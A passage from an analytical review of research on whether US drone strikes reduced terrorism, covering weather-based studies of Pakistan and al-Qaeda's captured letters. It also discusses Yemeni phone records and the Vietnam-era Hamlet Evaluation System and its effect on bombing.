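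They first measured how much wind reduces drone strikes. On a day when gusts at Miran Shah were 10 km/h stronger, there were 0.021 fewer strikes, about a fifth of the daily average of 0.10. They then used the same gusts to predict attacks. Their coefficients imply that such a day was followed by a week with 0.092 fewer attacks a day. If wind affects attacks only by stopping drones, each strike leads to 0.092 ÷ 0.021, or about 4.4, extra attacks a day for a week.

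Mahmood and Jetter attribute 16% of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan in those years, and 2,964 deaths, to drone strikes. The published version, *Gone with the wind* (2023), gives a share of up to 19%. They also report that a leading Pakistani newspaper's coverage of drones became angrier, although it also used more positive emotional language.

The estimate is too large to accept as it stands. At 4.4 attacks a day, each strike would cause about 31 attacks in a week, and 420 strikes would cause about 12,900, more than the 11,461 attacks from all causes in the data. Mahmood and Jetter arrive at 16% by multiplying 4.4 by the average of 0.10 strikes a day, which counts one day of each strike's effect instead of seven. The published article's main estimate is lower, at 2.9 a day, but still implies that strikes caused three quarters of all attacks. However, the margin of error is wide, and its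 lower end would reduce the share to about a quarter. The estimate also applies only to strikes that wind can prevent, which may not be typical.

Mahmood and Jetter checked whether wind affects attacks other than through drone strikes by testing whether gusts predict attacks on the same day. They found no significant link. Their estimate was 0.05 fewer attacks for every 10 km/h, plus or minus about 0.10. Their whole finding rests on a difference of 0.092, so the test could have missed a direct effect of that size.

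In *Comment on “Gone with the Wind”*, Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023) reproduced every result in the article and then allowed each year to have its own average level of strikes and attacks. The link between wind and strikes disappeared. In 2013 and 2014, windier days had, if anything, more strikes. The estimated effect changed from 2.9 more attacks a day to 3.7 fewer, with a margin of error of about ten either way, which is too imprecise to show whether strikes increase or reduce attacks.

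The method was appealing because wind varies by chance from day to day, but most of the original result came from less windy years happening to have more drone strikes. Years also differ in army offensives, elections and the strength of the Pakistani Taliban, and wind can't be used to separate the effects of those from the effects of drones. Haddad and colleagues note that the finding held in their three other checks, but none of those dealt with differences between years. The wind method therefore can't show whether drones increased or reduced attacks.

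### Cloud, and strikes that come later

Saeed and Spagat instead predicted strikes in North Waziristan from cloud, rain and the closure of a drone base in Pakistan, all of which worked better than wind in their data. They counted suicide bombings across the country from July 2008 to the end of 2016. They estimate that each strike caused at least one suicide bombing within a month, usually less than 400 kilometres away, and that strikes that killed leaders provoked a stronger reaction. They attribute 27% to 33% of the suicide bombings in the period to drones.

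The base closure is the weakest part of this because it only divides the period into a before and an after, and much else between the United States and Pakistan was changing at the time. Pakistan closed the base in anger at a US air attack that killed 24 of its soldiers in November 2011. Cloud has a different flaw, which is that it may also have changed how militants behaved. Johnston and Sarbahi cite a captured letter in which Osama bin Laden advised followers to stay in their safe houses on clear days.

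Bad weather may also delay a strike instead of preventing it. *Strategic Drones* (Alfano, Clarr and colleagues, 2025) describes leaked US military rules under which an approved strike remains valid for 60 days. It also finds that unusual cloud shortly before US elections led the United States to postpone strikes or carry them out in another country. A study based on weather would then compare earlier strikes with later ones. If strikes provoke attacks, the delayed strikes should provoke theirs a few weeks later, and the gap in attacks between windy and calm days should close. Mahmood and Jetter found that the gap was just as wide after 15 to 60 days, which looks more like gradual change from year to year than revenge. This inference is tentative because the 60-day rule is a military one, and the CIA ran nearly all the strikes in Pakistan.

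Alfano and colleagues mainly studied what drives the timing of strikes. Under President Obama, drone strikes in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen became more frequent in the five weeks before national elections. The increase was about as large as the one after US casualties. Drone strikes were also more likely in weeks when cable news was more critical of the president. Neither pattern appeared for piloted air strikes, which are less popular with voters. Strikes under President Trump showed no election pattern.

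This finding probably doesn't undermine Johnston and Sarbahi's claim that timing is mostly accidental, because militants in Waziristan seem unlikely to plan around American elections or cable news. It does raise a problem for the link between strikes and objectives, since a strike that improves the president's approval rating benefits the person who ordered it, whatever happens in Pakistan afterwards.

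### Somalia and Yemen

Almost all of this evidence comes from one campaign in one country. *Air Supremacy Is Not Enough* (Baronchelli, Foresta and colleagues, 2025) is an exception, covering strikes by drones and piloted aircraft in Somalia and Yemen from 2016 to 2020. It used a Cox model, which is related to the survival model Price used, and found that strikes by either kind of aircraft had very limited effects on terrorist attacks.

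Mir would expect drones to be less effective in Yemen than in Pakistan. He argues that they work when the attacker knows the local population in detail and can act on leads quickly. In Pakistan, the CIA had a large fleet, nearby bases and covert help from Pakistani intelligence. In Yemen, until 2013, US forces lacked constant surveillance and a capable partner, and operated under strict rules.

That explanation only partly fits the later period. In March 2017, President Trump removed the need for White House approval of strikes in Somalia and parts of Yemen, so slow authorization cannot explain much of the result, though poor local knowledge still could. A model built around individual strikes may also miss a constant background of fear, as Johnston and Sarbahi's weekly comparison does.

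### The near-certainty rule

The campaign in Pakistan also changed while researchers were measuring it. In May 2013, President Obama announced that strikes outside declared war zones would require near certainty that no civilian would die, rather than the reasonable certainty required earlier. Under the new rules, the target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, capture had to be infeasible, and officials had to be nearly certain of the target's identity.

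In *Double Standards*, Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021) found a sudden change in civilian deaths from drone strikes in Pakistan in 2011, about two years before the speech. Officials told them that the stricter standard was already in use by then. They estimate that the standard saved 12 civilian lives a month, or two per strike, and about 320 in total. *The Legitimacy of Drone Warfare*, Chapa's (2025) review of a later book by Lushenko and Raman, lists the 2011 date as one of the book's four main claims.

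A sudden break at a date is good evidence only if nothing else changed at the same time, but much else changed in 2011. US commandos killed bin Laden in May, relations with Pakistan collapsed, and the number of strikes fell from about 120 in 2010 to 73. The estimate of two lives saved per strike accounts for the drop in strikes but not for a change in who was targeted. It also depends on which casualty count is used. Raman and colleagues used the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's. New America counts only 129 to 162 civilian deaths in Pakistan during Obama's entire presidency, which makes a saving of 320 lives hard to believe.

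The rule affects how to interpret the other studies because the strikes before and after it may amount to two different campaigns. Johnston and Sarbahi's data end in September 2011 and mostly describe strikes under the looser standard, while Mahmood and Jetter's data run to 2016 and include strikes under both standards.

Officials also hoped that killing fewer civilians would deprive militants of recruits, but these studies show little sign that it did. Gartzke and Walsh found no effect of civilian deaths on terrorism, and Mir found no surge in recruitment. Mir concludes that the case for protecting civilians has to be a moral one. This goes somewhat too far, because neither study rules out a slow effect over many years.

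### How much of the disagreement is about area and time

| Study | Area | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Sarbahi | Seven FATA agencies | 2007–2011 | Attacks on non-combatants in the week of a strike | 0.68, against an average of 0.88 |
| Mir and Moore | Part of FATA open to drones | From 2008 | Insurgent attacks per month | 9 to 13 fewer |
| Gartzke and Walsh | Pakistani cities | US drone campaign | Attacks on civilians | More, after strikes that killed militants |
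| Mahmood and Jetter | Pakistan | 2006–2016 | Attacks per day over the next week | 2.9 to 4.4 more, but nothing once years differ |
| Saeed and Spagat | Pakistan | 2008–2016 | Suicide bombings over the next month | At least one more per strike |
| Baronchelli and colleagues | Somalia and Yemen | 2016–2020 | Terrorist attacks | Very limited effect |
| Raman and colleagues | Pakistan | 2002–2019 | Civilians killed by drones | 12 fewer a month under the stricter rule |

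The first three results are compatible. Militants under drones in Waziristan attacked less, and more of their attacks on civilians took place in cities. The increase in attacks that Rigterink found after leaders' deaths is also compatible with the decrease that Johnston and Sarbahi found, because most of the attacks she counted happened in other countries and over several months. The length of time measured can reverse a result even within one dataset. In Jaeger and Siddique's data, attacks in Pakistan rose in the first week after a strike and fell in the second. Fixed borders cause a similar problem, and Georgia Papadogeorgou and colleagues avoided them in their work on air strikes in Iraq.

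Other contradictions remain after matching the studies by area and period. Mahmood and Jetter split their data and found that strikes increased attacks inside FATA too, where Johnston and Sarbahi found a decrease. The studies cover different years and define attacks differently, but neither difference seems large enough to explain why one found a quarter fewer attacks and the other several more a day. More likely, Mahmood and Jetter's wind method failed. Johnston and Sarbahi's estimate has its own problems, but it does not depend on comparing one year with another.

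The two studies based on weather also disagree. Saeed and Spagat report at least one extra suicide bombing per strike within a month. Mahmood and Jetter examined suicide attacks separately and found no significant increase for up to two months. Both studies cover all of Pakistan over nearly the same years, but they use different attack databases and different kinds of weather, and one of those choices must affect the results a good deal.

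*Do remotely piloted aerial vehicles make terrorism more costly for terrorists?*, a study of Pakistan from 2008 to 2013, reports that strikes reduced terrorism nationally, despite some harmful spillover. This contradicts Mahmood and Jetter, and a difference in area cannot explain why, since both studies are about the same country. The study has the usual problem that strikes do not happen at random, and Mahmood and Jetter's method for dealing with that problem did not work. It is therefore still unknown whether drones raised or lowered the number of attacks in Pakistan as a whole, but the evidence for a local decrease is fairly good.

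The national total is a closer measure of what Pakistan wanted from the campaign than of what the United States wanted. The first US aim was to prevent attacks on Americans at home, which are too rare for any of these methods to detect a change. Mir thinks the damage to al-Qaeda was enough to disrupt its plots against the United States. That is a reasonable inference from its loss of bases and men, but no study in the table measures the effect on those plots.

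## Captured documents, phone records and effects on other groups

Al-Qaeda's letters are the best public evidence of what drone strikes did to its plans for attacking the West. US commandos took them from Osama bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, when they killed him in May 2011. In the letters, leaders complain of staff shortages and cancelled meetings, which don't show up in counts of attacks. Researchers have also studied propaganda, phone records from Yemen and the behaviour of groups that lost nobody to find other effects missing from these counts. The strikes damaged al-Qaeda's headquarters, but the damage took years to appear, and researchers still know very little about whether strikes brought militants new recruits.

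### What al-Qaeda's leaders wrote to each other

*Were Drone Strikes Effective?* (Loidolt, 2022) examines more than 400 of these documents, including about 250 letters to or from senior leaders. Loidolt works at the US Defense Department's National Defense University. The CIA had released about 470,000 files, so he searched the text documents for leaders' names and words such as "drones" and "martyrdom", then scanned the shorter ones for anything he had missed. He looked for signs of damage such as empty posts, doubts about a successor, fewer meetings, or people leaving the tribal areas.

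| | 2005 to early 2008 | Mid-2008 to 2009 | 2010 to early 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the dead | Successors ready in most posts | Too few qualified people for attacks abroad | Shortages of commanders, clerics and smugglers too |
| Meetings and letters | Few restrictions | Few restrictions | Meetings halted, replies take months |
| Safe haven in FATA | Leaders comfortable | Leaders comfortable, members still arriving | Partial moves, then an order to leave |

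The branch that planned attacks in the West suffered first. Abu Saleh al-Somali, who took it over in early 2008, called himself "not competent", and in April 2009 he complained that he lacked trained people. Bin Laden wanted to replace him, but Attiya Abd al-Rahman, a senior leader in Pakistan, replied that nobody suitable was left after the deaths of two other men in the branch. A drone killed Abu Saleh that December. By late 2010 Attiya had taken charge of foreign attacks himself, although he already found his existing job overwhelming. Bin Laden had also rejected both men proposed to lead a large attack in the United States.

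Preventing such attacks was the first US aim, so this evidence is more relevant to the campaign's purpose than any count of attacks in Pakistan. However, it concerns staff rather than plots. Another commander, Younis al-Mauritani, was receiving orders and support for attacks on oil tankers as late as spring 2011.

The damage came late because al-Qaeda could at first replace people as fast as it lost them. Strikes were rare before 2008, and the group had deputies and succession plans. Its explosives expert had trained other instructors before a drone killed him in July 2008, and in 2009 a senior leader could still run an intensive leadership course. As strikes multiplied, they killed both leaders and their potential successors, and by mid-2010 the survivors could no longer safely meet to train anyone. Jordan's theory of organizational resilience fits the early years much better than the later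 ones. The letters also fit a threshold effect, in which early strikes achieve little and later ones achieve more, although US surveillance was improving at the same time.

Officials claimed some of this damage before it happened. In 2009 the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, said al-Qaeda was seeking shelter elsewhere and called this one measure of success. But in March of that year a senior al-Qaeda figure wrote that conditions in the tribal areas had gone from "good to better", and in June Attiya reported that members had arrived from Iran and that the group was ready to receive bin Laden's family. Al-Qaeda began moving out about a year later.

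Al-Qaeda moved some of its men to places that studies of FATA do not cover. In June 2010 Attiya proposed sending men and their families to Sindh and Baluchistan, and by October he was moving operatives into Afghanistan. Bin Laden authorized a complete evacuation in January 2011, after reading extracts from a book by the journalist Bob Woodward about US surveillance of the area. This supports the studies that found fewer attacks in FATA, but also the suspicion that some of the violence moved to cities such as Karachi, the capital of Sindh. In the letters, the leaders discussed where to hide rather than where to attack, so the letters can't show how many attacks moved with the men.

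The letters give weaker support to Rigterink's idea that strikes increase violence by loosening leaders' control. Discipline slipped in 2010, when some Pakistani members wanted to defect and the head of the Yemeni branch objected to bin Laden's advice to show restraint. But leaders had similar trouble with subordinates in 2008, before they cut back their meetings, and money was also running short in 2010. Contact with distant branches had been poor for years, partly because of Pakistani army operations and badly organized couriers. Letters that the North African branch wrote between January and May 2009 did not reach bin Laden until September. Branches sometimes followed his lead, but the poor contact strengthens the doubt about how much control leaders in FATA had over distant fighters in the first place.

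Letters to bin Laden are also biased. They come from a few men at the top and stop in May 2011, and a deputy who wanted permission to move, or an excuse for slow work, had reason to stress the bombing. Attiya did not always do so, however, and played down the losses in 2008. Loidolt also treats silence inconsistently. He assumes that a problem did not exist if leaders never mention it, but when Attiya lists ten deaths without naming any successors, Loidolt takes the omission as a sign of a shortage of replacements. This matters most for his conclusion that the strikes did not backfire, which relies on the leaders never having written that they did. Like the militants Mir interviewed, bin Laden's correspondents would probably not have noticed people who joined a different group.

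### Propaganda as a gauge of strength

In *Do Drone Strikes Degrade Al Qaeda?*, Smith and Walsh (2013) used al-Qaeda's propaganda output to measure the effect of strikes. Walsh explains the choice in the Strategic Studies Institute's *The Effectiveness of Drone Strikes in Counterinsurgency and Counterterrorism Campaigns* (2013), written with US Army War College funding. Attacks in Afghanistan and Pakistan may reveal little about al-Qaeda in particular, and outsiders can't see its fundraising. Its propaganda is public, and bin Laden called the media war one of the strongest methods available. If drone strikes were weakening al-Qaeda, it should have published less.

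Smith and Walsh compared strikes with the frequency and length of al-Qaeda's releases, week by week, from January 2006 to November 2011. They found no sign that strikes reduced output.

Propaganda output is probably a poor gauge of the harm done by the strikes. Taken alone, it would suggest little harm, even though the period includes 2010, when al-Qaeda's leaders could not fill important posts and had stopped meeting. A few people with a camera can keep up a steady output after a group has lost its planners and smugglers. Leaders may also protect media work because they value it so highly, which was one of the reasons for choosing it as a measure. A count of releases also doesn't reflect delays, such as when security restrictions held up one of bin Laden's audio statements.

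*Limited Intervention* (Watts, Johnston and colleagues, 2017), a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, examined both propaganda and attacks. In North Waziristan there was about one fewer attack for every five strikes, and the number of propaganda statements fell very slightly. In Yemen attacks rose by about one for every two strikes over six months, and the number of statements did not change. Propaganda therefore stayed almost flat whether attacks fell or rose. The Pakistani estimate is very close to Johnston and Sarbahi's, but it is not independent support because Johnston worked on both. In months when Pakistan-based militants lost a senior figure, they issued about three more statements than usual. Watts and colleagues see a possible backlash, but the extra statements could also be eulogies, in which case a successful strike would raise a measure that is supposed to fall.

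Output also varies widely from year to year. IntelCenter's *al-Qaeda as-Sahab Audio/Video Releases Up 214% in 2022* (2023) counts seven releases by al-Qaeda's media wing in 2021 and 22 in 2022, the year a drone strike killed the group's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri. The annual figure doesn't show how many releases came before his death in July, but anyone using it to gauge the group's strength would conclude that al-Qaeda was recovering.

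US commanders have used a group's propaganda output to gauge how much their operations have weakened it. In December 2017 US Central Command said that its operations had degraded the propaganda of al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch, citing a newsletter that had appeared three times a month and then stopped. According to Long War Journal's *AQAP remains under pressure* (2018), the United States and its allies had spent years targeting the people who produced the branch's propaganda. When media staff are targets, a drop in propaganda is a poor guide to the state of the rest of the group, because killing a newsletter's editors can stop publication while the bomb-makers carry on. Stopping the propaganda may still be worthwhile, since Central Command said that such material inspired lone attackers.

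A count also doesn't measure content. Marina Powers tracked 26 accusations against the United States in al-Qaeda propaganda before and during the years of drone strikes. Vague charges of meddling and immorality became less common, and specific charges that Americans were cowardly, broke the law and killed civilians indiscriminately became more common. Al-Qaeda evidently thought the strikes were useful material, though this doesn't show that the message persuaded anyone.

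### Twelve billion phone records

Phone records from Yemen cover civilians who live near strikes, a group that attack counts leave out. *Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records* (Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues, 2025) analyses more than 12 billion calls and texts by about six million customers of one phone company between January 2010 and October 2012. Each record gives the time and the towers that handled the call, which indicate a rough location. The US Army and Defense Department funded the work.

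The United States carried out 108 known strikes in Yemen in those months, 74 of them in areas with phone coverage. The team tracked the about 85,000 people who made a call within 15 miles (24 km) of a strike around the time it happened, and compared their movements before and after the strike.

| Time after the strike | Change among people who had been nearby |
|---|---|
| Same day | They travel 6.5 km farther than usual on average, a rise of 24% |
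| One day | About 4,500 people, or 5%, have left the area |
| Five days | About half of those who left have returned |
| Three weeks | Daily travel is still 2.5 km above normal |
| One month | More than 1,000 people are still away |
| Six weeks | Average distance from the strike site peaks, at 13.5 km above normal |

Calls increased even faster. *Hidden Costs of Precision* (Irregular Warfare Initiative, 2026), by the same team, reports that call volumes within 15 miles of a strike doubled in the first hour. Within 80 minutes, another 84,000 people had received a call from someone near a strike.

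About 90% of the strikes caused no reported civilian deaths, yet people still fled. A strike that killed ten civilians displaced about 41 more people for at least a month than one that killed none.

Bertolotti and colleagues also conclude that drones displace more people than other violence does. After five deadly events without drones, including a factory explosion and a bombing at the presidential palace, an average of 1.7% of the people nearby left, and nobody stayed away for more than thirty days. This comparison is weaker than the rest of the study because the populations were very different. If 6.5 km is a rise of 24%, people near drone strikes normally travelled about 27 km a day, whereas the same calculation gives between 5 and 9 km for the other five events. Some of the people near drone strikes may have been travellers who would have moved on anyway.

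Other causes could also inflate the main estimates. The phone company records a location only when someone uses a phone, so a burst of calls would reveal some travel that normally goes unrecorded. That could exaggerate the change on the first day, but not absences a month later. Strikes peaked in 2012 during Yemeni government offensives, which could also have driven people out. But the records miss family members without phones and customers of other companies, so the true number of displaced people could be considerably higher.

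These findings identify a harm that the attack-count studies leave out, but they neither support nor weaken those studies' results. The researchers acknowledge that their data cannot show whether the campaign met its objectives, but they write that its tactical successes "generate strategic costs". That is plausible but unproven, because nobody has tracked whether the displaced people became more willing to help militants.

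### Groups that lost nobody

A killing might frighten other groups or provoke them. Criminologists call the effect of a punishment on people who did not receive it general deterrence. Fisher and Becker (2025), in *Successful for whom?*, looked for this effect after bin Laden's death by grouping countries by how their deaths from terrorism rose or fell over time. His killing coincided with an increase in many, but not all, countries, including some where deaths had been falling.

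This finding weakens any claim that the killing deterred terrorists worldwide, but it is poor evidence that the killing provoked them, because it concerns a single event in 2011, the year in which wars began in Syria and Libya and US troops left Iraq. Carson (2017), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of High-Profile Targeted Killings in the War on Terror*, studied how several killings affected the wider jihadist movement. Most had no influence or were followed by a backlash. Both studies are consistent with the evidence that killing al-Qaeda's leaders has not reduced attacks worldwide.

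Capturing a group's leader may deter other groups, while killing the leader may not. This claim goes back to a 2018 article in *International Studies Quarterly* by the political scientist Yasutaka Tominaga, who combined Price's list of leaders lost between 1970 and 2008 with attacks in the Global Terrorism Database. According to PoliSciData's summary of the article, *How Killing One Militant Can Deter Others*, other groups carried out fewer operations after a capture, particularly if they were allies of the group that lost its leader. Killings did not appear to reduce militant operations "overall".

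According to its examiners, Tominaga's 2016 doctoral thesis at Osaka University, *Killing Two Birds with One Stone?*, found that killing a leader reduced the activity of nearby and allied groups by 65%, and that of allies alone by 90%. The group that lost its leader became 63% more active after a killing and 89% more active after a capture.

The two accounts can be reconciled if "overall" includes the group that lost its leader. A killing could then make that group more active and its allies less active, with no fall in the total. But in that case killings deter other groups too, and the contrast with captures is misleading. Alternatively, Tominaga's estimates may have changed between the thesis and the article, which would mean they depend heavily on how he built his model. Either way, his results are not a firm basis for choosing captures over killings. The data also end in 2008, before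 most US drone strikes.

A capture might still affect allies more, because a prisoner can reveal information. Johnston notes that Italian authorities used information from captured leaders of the Red Brigades, a left-wing militant group, to dismantle what remained of it. The United States learned from a captured operative, Hassan Ghul, that senior al-Qaeda figures were gathering in South Waziristan. Some of al-Qaeda's men also feared arrest, and Attiya reported in January 2011 that they were refusing to leave Waziristan because they "preferred death to being arrested". However, states usually make arrests where their police are strong, and strong policing would hold back other groups in the same area anyway.

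Allies might also become less active for reasons other than fear. *Leadership Targeting and Militant Alliance Breakdown* (Blair, Horowitz and Potter, 2022) found that militant alliances were more likely to end after one partner lost its leader, especially its founder. An ally that loses access to a partner's money, training or weapons may carry out fewer attacks. Whether the cause is fear or lost support, a study that follows only the group that lost its leader would miss the change.

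### Opinion and recruitment

Surveys have found strong opposition to the strikes, but they do not measure what people did in response. In the summer of 2010 the New America Foundation surveyed about 1,000 people across FATA, and more than three quarters opposed US drone strikes. But Bertolotti and colleagues cite other research showing that some Pakistani civilians preferred drones to the likely alternative, a ground offensive by their own army. Survey answers therefore depend partly on whether the question mentions an alternative.

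In the 2018–19 Arab Barometer survey, 93% of respondents in Yemen said US foreign policy was bad for their country, and 84% called attacks on the United States a "logical consequence" of its actions in the region. These figures cover the whole country, not just the areas that drones struck. By then a Saudi-led coalition with US support had been bombing Yemen for several years, so the survey can't show how much of the anger was about drones.

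People can also hate the strikes and still want the militants to leave. Thousands demonstrated in FATA in 2006 against US strikes, but bin Laden later warned his branches not to ask too much of local tribes, because al-Qaeda's hosts in Waziristan had said openly that the bombing had exhausted them. Loidolt found no letter in which leaders reported gaining local support from the strikes. A survey question about drones would not show whether people who condemn the strikes would also refuse to rent houses to militants.

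Recruitment is harder to measure than opinion because armed groups keep their membership secret and very few people join them. Suppose strikes drove 500 men to join militants in a region of four million people. That is one person in 8,000, so a survey of 1,000 people would probably not include any of them, and any it did reach would have good reason to lie. Attack counts are also a poor measure of recruitment, since a recruit may not take part in an attack until much later, if ever. The Yemeni phone records can't identify recruits either. They show that about 3% of the people who fled strikes, some 135 subscribers, went to areas outside government control, but not why they went there.

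Al-Qaeda's letters show that in the summer of 2010 its leaders were struggling to control the many foreign fighters who had come to FATA, but could not find one competent man to run attacks abroad. Bin Laden wanted newcomers to keep coming, and called them a "lifeline and replacement for those we have lost". Even an accurate count of recruits would have made the organization look healthy, despite its shortage of experienced people.

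## Scored targets in South Vietnam and Ukraine

In the campaigns discussed so far, officials mostly used numbers to judge strikes afterwards. In South Vietnam and Ukraine, governments also used them to decide where to bomb or which hits to reward. The US military graded South Vietnamese settlements by computer, and planners considered the grades when choosing where to send aircraft. The bombing that resulted from low grades appears to have strengthened the insurgents. Ukraine gives its units points for verified hits, which they spend on equipment. The points have changed which targets crews attack, sometimes for the worse, and officials have revised them repeatedly.

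### The body count

The United States wanted a stable, non-communist South Vietnam that could survive without large-scale American help. Its strategy depended on reaching a "crossover point", at which the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, would lose more people to death and defection than they recruited. Counting enemy dead was an obvious way to measure progress, but it covered only losses and not recruitment, like a count of dead al-Qaeda commanders. Attacks that also kill civilians may increase recruitment.

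In *No Sure Victory*, Daddis (2011) disputes the common belief that the body count was the US Army's only measure of progress. War on the Rocks, a defence policy site that draws on his book, reports that the American command collected more than 180 measures and that its commander, General William Westmoreland, knew the limits of the body count. The worst distortions arose among units in the field, which relied on the count too heavily and had reason to inflate it. Having more measures did not solve the problem. In a review of the book, Crane (2012) endorses its argument that the Army's assessment system "mistook effort for progress".

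Several of the Army's preferred metrics measured effort. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, list the body count, the ratio of American to enemy deaths, days of large-unit operations and ammunition fired. In 1967 the Army took over some districts from the US Marine Corps and fired far more shells there than the marines had, even on days when it met no enemy, so it scored higher on the ammunition measure. In those districts, 88% of its rounds were "harassment and interdiction" fire, which had no specific target. Refugee numbers grew five times as fast as before.

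The body count created a worse incentive because dead civilians could raise it. Many Viet Cong were part-time fighters who lived in their own villages, and soldiers often could not tell them from their neighbours. In 1970 an internal report by the Army's general counsel found "a certain inescapable logic" in the charge that the emphasis on body counts led troops to break the rules of engagement. That finding does not show how many civilians died because of this emphasis.

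The marines preferred to measure pacification work, such as development projects and cooperation with local forces. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets within 25 km of the boundary between the marines' region and the Army's. Hamlets on the marines' side were 56 percentage points less likely to have an armed Viet Cong presence and 48 points less likely to be attacked, though the Viet Cong's political organization was about as active on both sides. The comparison covers only 302 hamlets and can't separate the effect of the measures from that of the strategies, because each service measured the work it already believed in.

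### From 169 questions to one grade

The United States introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System in 1967 to track security in the countryside. At first, American district advisers graded each hamlet from A to E based on their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions, so the government hired a consulting firm to design an objective version. From July 1969, advisers and their staff answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy, some monthly and some quarterly. A mainframe computer converted the answers into a grade.

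The computer first assumed that a hamlet was equally likely to belong to any of five classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). It then updated those chances with each answer, using a table of how often hamlets in each class would give that answer. Suppose an adviser reports no recent attack, and the table gives this answer a probability of 90% in an A hamlet, 70% in a B, 50% in a C, 30% in a D and 10% in an E. By Bayes's rule, the chances of the five classes change from 20% each to 36%, 28%, 20%, 12% and 4%. With 5 points for an A, 4 for a B and so on down to 1 for an E, the hamlet's expected score is

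0.36 × 5 + 0.28 × 4 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.12 × 2 + 0.04 × 1 = 3.8.

A hamlet with three equally reassuring answers would score 4.45, and one with four would score 4.60. The computer rounded scores to the nearest whole number, so the first hamlet would get a 4 and the second a 5.

The real system did this separately for 19 topics, then combined the rounded scores two or three at a time until one grade remained. It combined two scores by averaging them and rounding down. If a hamlet had topic scores of 4.7 and 4.49, they rounded to 5 and 4, which combined to give a 4, or a B. A hamlet with 4.7 and 4.5 had two 5s and got an A.

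The probabilities in the tables were less objective than they looked. The designers asked military officers to estimate them, discarded the most extreme of the widely varying replies and averaged the rest. Each grade therefore combined reports about a hamlet with officers' guesses about what such reports meant. The grades were still informative, since large changes in them closely tracked changes in security.

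### Near-identical hamlets, different bombing

Air Force planners used the grades, along with factors such as enemy movements and the position of friendly troops, to allocate preplanned missions each week. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to real-time intelligence. Planners once had to answer a detailed set of questions before they allocated a mission, but the Air Force simplified the process as the air war grew, which made a single letter summarizing a hamlet's security useful to them.

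Dell and Querubin recognized that the rounding created something close to an experiment. A hamlet just below a rounding threshold was almost the same as one just above it but got a worse grade. Nobody in the field could deliberately move a hamlet's score across a threshold, because the computer never printed the unrounded scores and the probability tables were classified. Dell and Querubin reconstructed the scores using data tapes that survived because of a lawsuit against IBM and probability tables found in uncatalogued military documents.

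In the next quarter, the share of months with air or artillery strikes was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above it, against an average of 28%. From then until the US withdrawal, the difference was 4.4 points, against an average of 26%. The two groups were bombed about equally before they were graded. The grades also made no difference to bombing in 1969, when the computer was already producing them but the military had not yet sent them to planners. Both findings suggest that the grades caused the later difference in bombing.

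Dell and Querubin estimated the effect of the bombing itself by dividing the difference in later outcomes by the difference in bombing. The table compares average bombing with no bombing.

| Outcome | Average | Estimated change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Village has an active Viet Cong guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 |
| Viet Cong political organization is active | 25% | +25 |
| Armed Viet Cong are present | 19% | +15 |
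| Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 |
| All village committee posts are filled | 84% | −21 |
| Households take part in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 |

The village squads were made up of local people, so the increase did not come only from insurgents moving in from elsewhere. Nearby villages did not become safer either. The results also contradict the American hope that bombing would strengthen the South Vietnamese state by convincing people that it would win.

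Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade and made further bombing more likely. This could happen without anyone falsifying anything. The grade measured a hamlet's insecurity reasonably well, but planners needed to know whether bombing would make the hamlet more secure. This feedback is closest to the causal route, one of the four routes to divergence described earlier.

The Viet Cong body count also rose around hamlets that were bombed more, so an officer who relied on it would have thought the bombing was succeeding in places where the insurgents were getting stronger. The rise is hard to interpret because the count was exaggerated and included civilians.

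### How far to trust the estimates

The estimates are imprecise, partly because a worse grade changed the amount of bombing only slightly. The increase in guerrilla squads could be anywhere from about 5 to 49 points, and the increase in attacks just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The standard test of whether the link between grades and bombing is strong enough to use gives 14.9 for the following quarter and 11.5 for the longer period, not far above the usual minimum of 10.

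Some of the estimated effects are also too large to apply to every hamlet. The Viet Cong's political organization was active in 25% of cases, and average bombing is estimated to have added 25 percentage points. If that were true of all hamlets, the organization would have been active almost nowhere without the bombing, which is hard to believe. Either the estimate is too high, or the hamlets whose bombing depended on their grade were unusually sensitive to bombing.

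Most of those hamlets were also fairly secure. About 81% of the observations are near the line between grades A and B or between B and C, and only 3% are near the line between D and E. Advisers did not collect answers in hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled. Where planners had detailed intelligence about an important target, they would have bombed it whatever the grade. The study therefore measures the effect of bombing places that planners knew relatively little about. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a drone strike on a named man, particularly since half the bombs from the F-105, a common American aircraft of the time, landed more than 447 feet (136 metres) from their target.

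Hamlets on either side of the line between C and D were bombed about equally, and their later security was similar. Security differed at the lines where bombing differed. This pattern makes it more likely that bombing caused the differences in security. However, the main data do not separate air strikes from artillery fire, and the Air Force's own bombing records are too incomplete to do so reliably.

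The data may also be biased, because the advisers who supplied it had a stake in how the war appeared. They might have reported fewer insurgents to show that bombing worked, or more to justify it. Dell and Querubin therefore checked military records and surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, which supported the same conclusion. The effects were also similar in the year after the Americans left, when the South Vietnamese collected the data.

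Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, had already found that bombing helped the Viet Cong. They followed more than 10,000 hamlets from July to December 1969. Of the hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, 74% of those bombed in September were still fully controlled in December, compared with 51% of those not bombed. Among hamlets under moderate Viet Cong control, 39% of the bombed ones moved towards government control, compared with nearly 50% of the others.

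Kocher and colleagues chose to measure control because attack counts are ambiguous. A village with no attacks may be securely under government control, or so firmly under insurgent control that the insurgents do not need to attack. Kocher and colleagues suggest this as one reason why Jason Lyall's study of Chechnya found fewer insurgent attacks after Russian shelling. The same doubt applies to the studies of Pakistan that count attacks.

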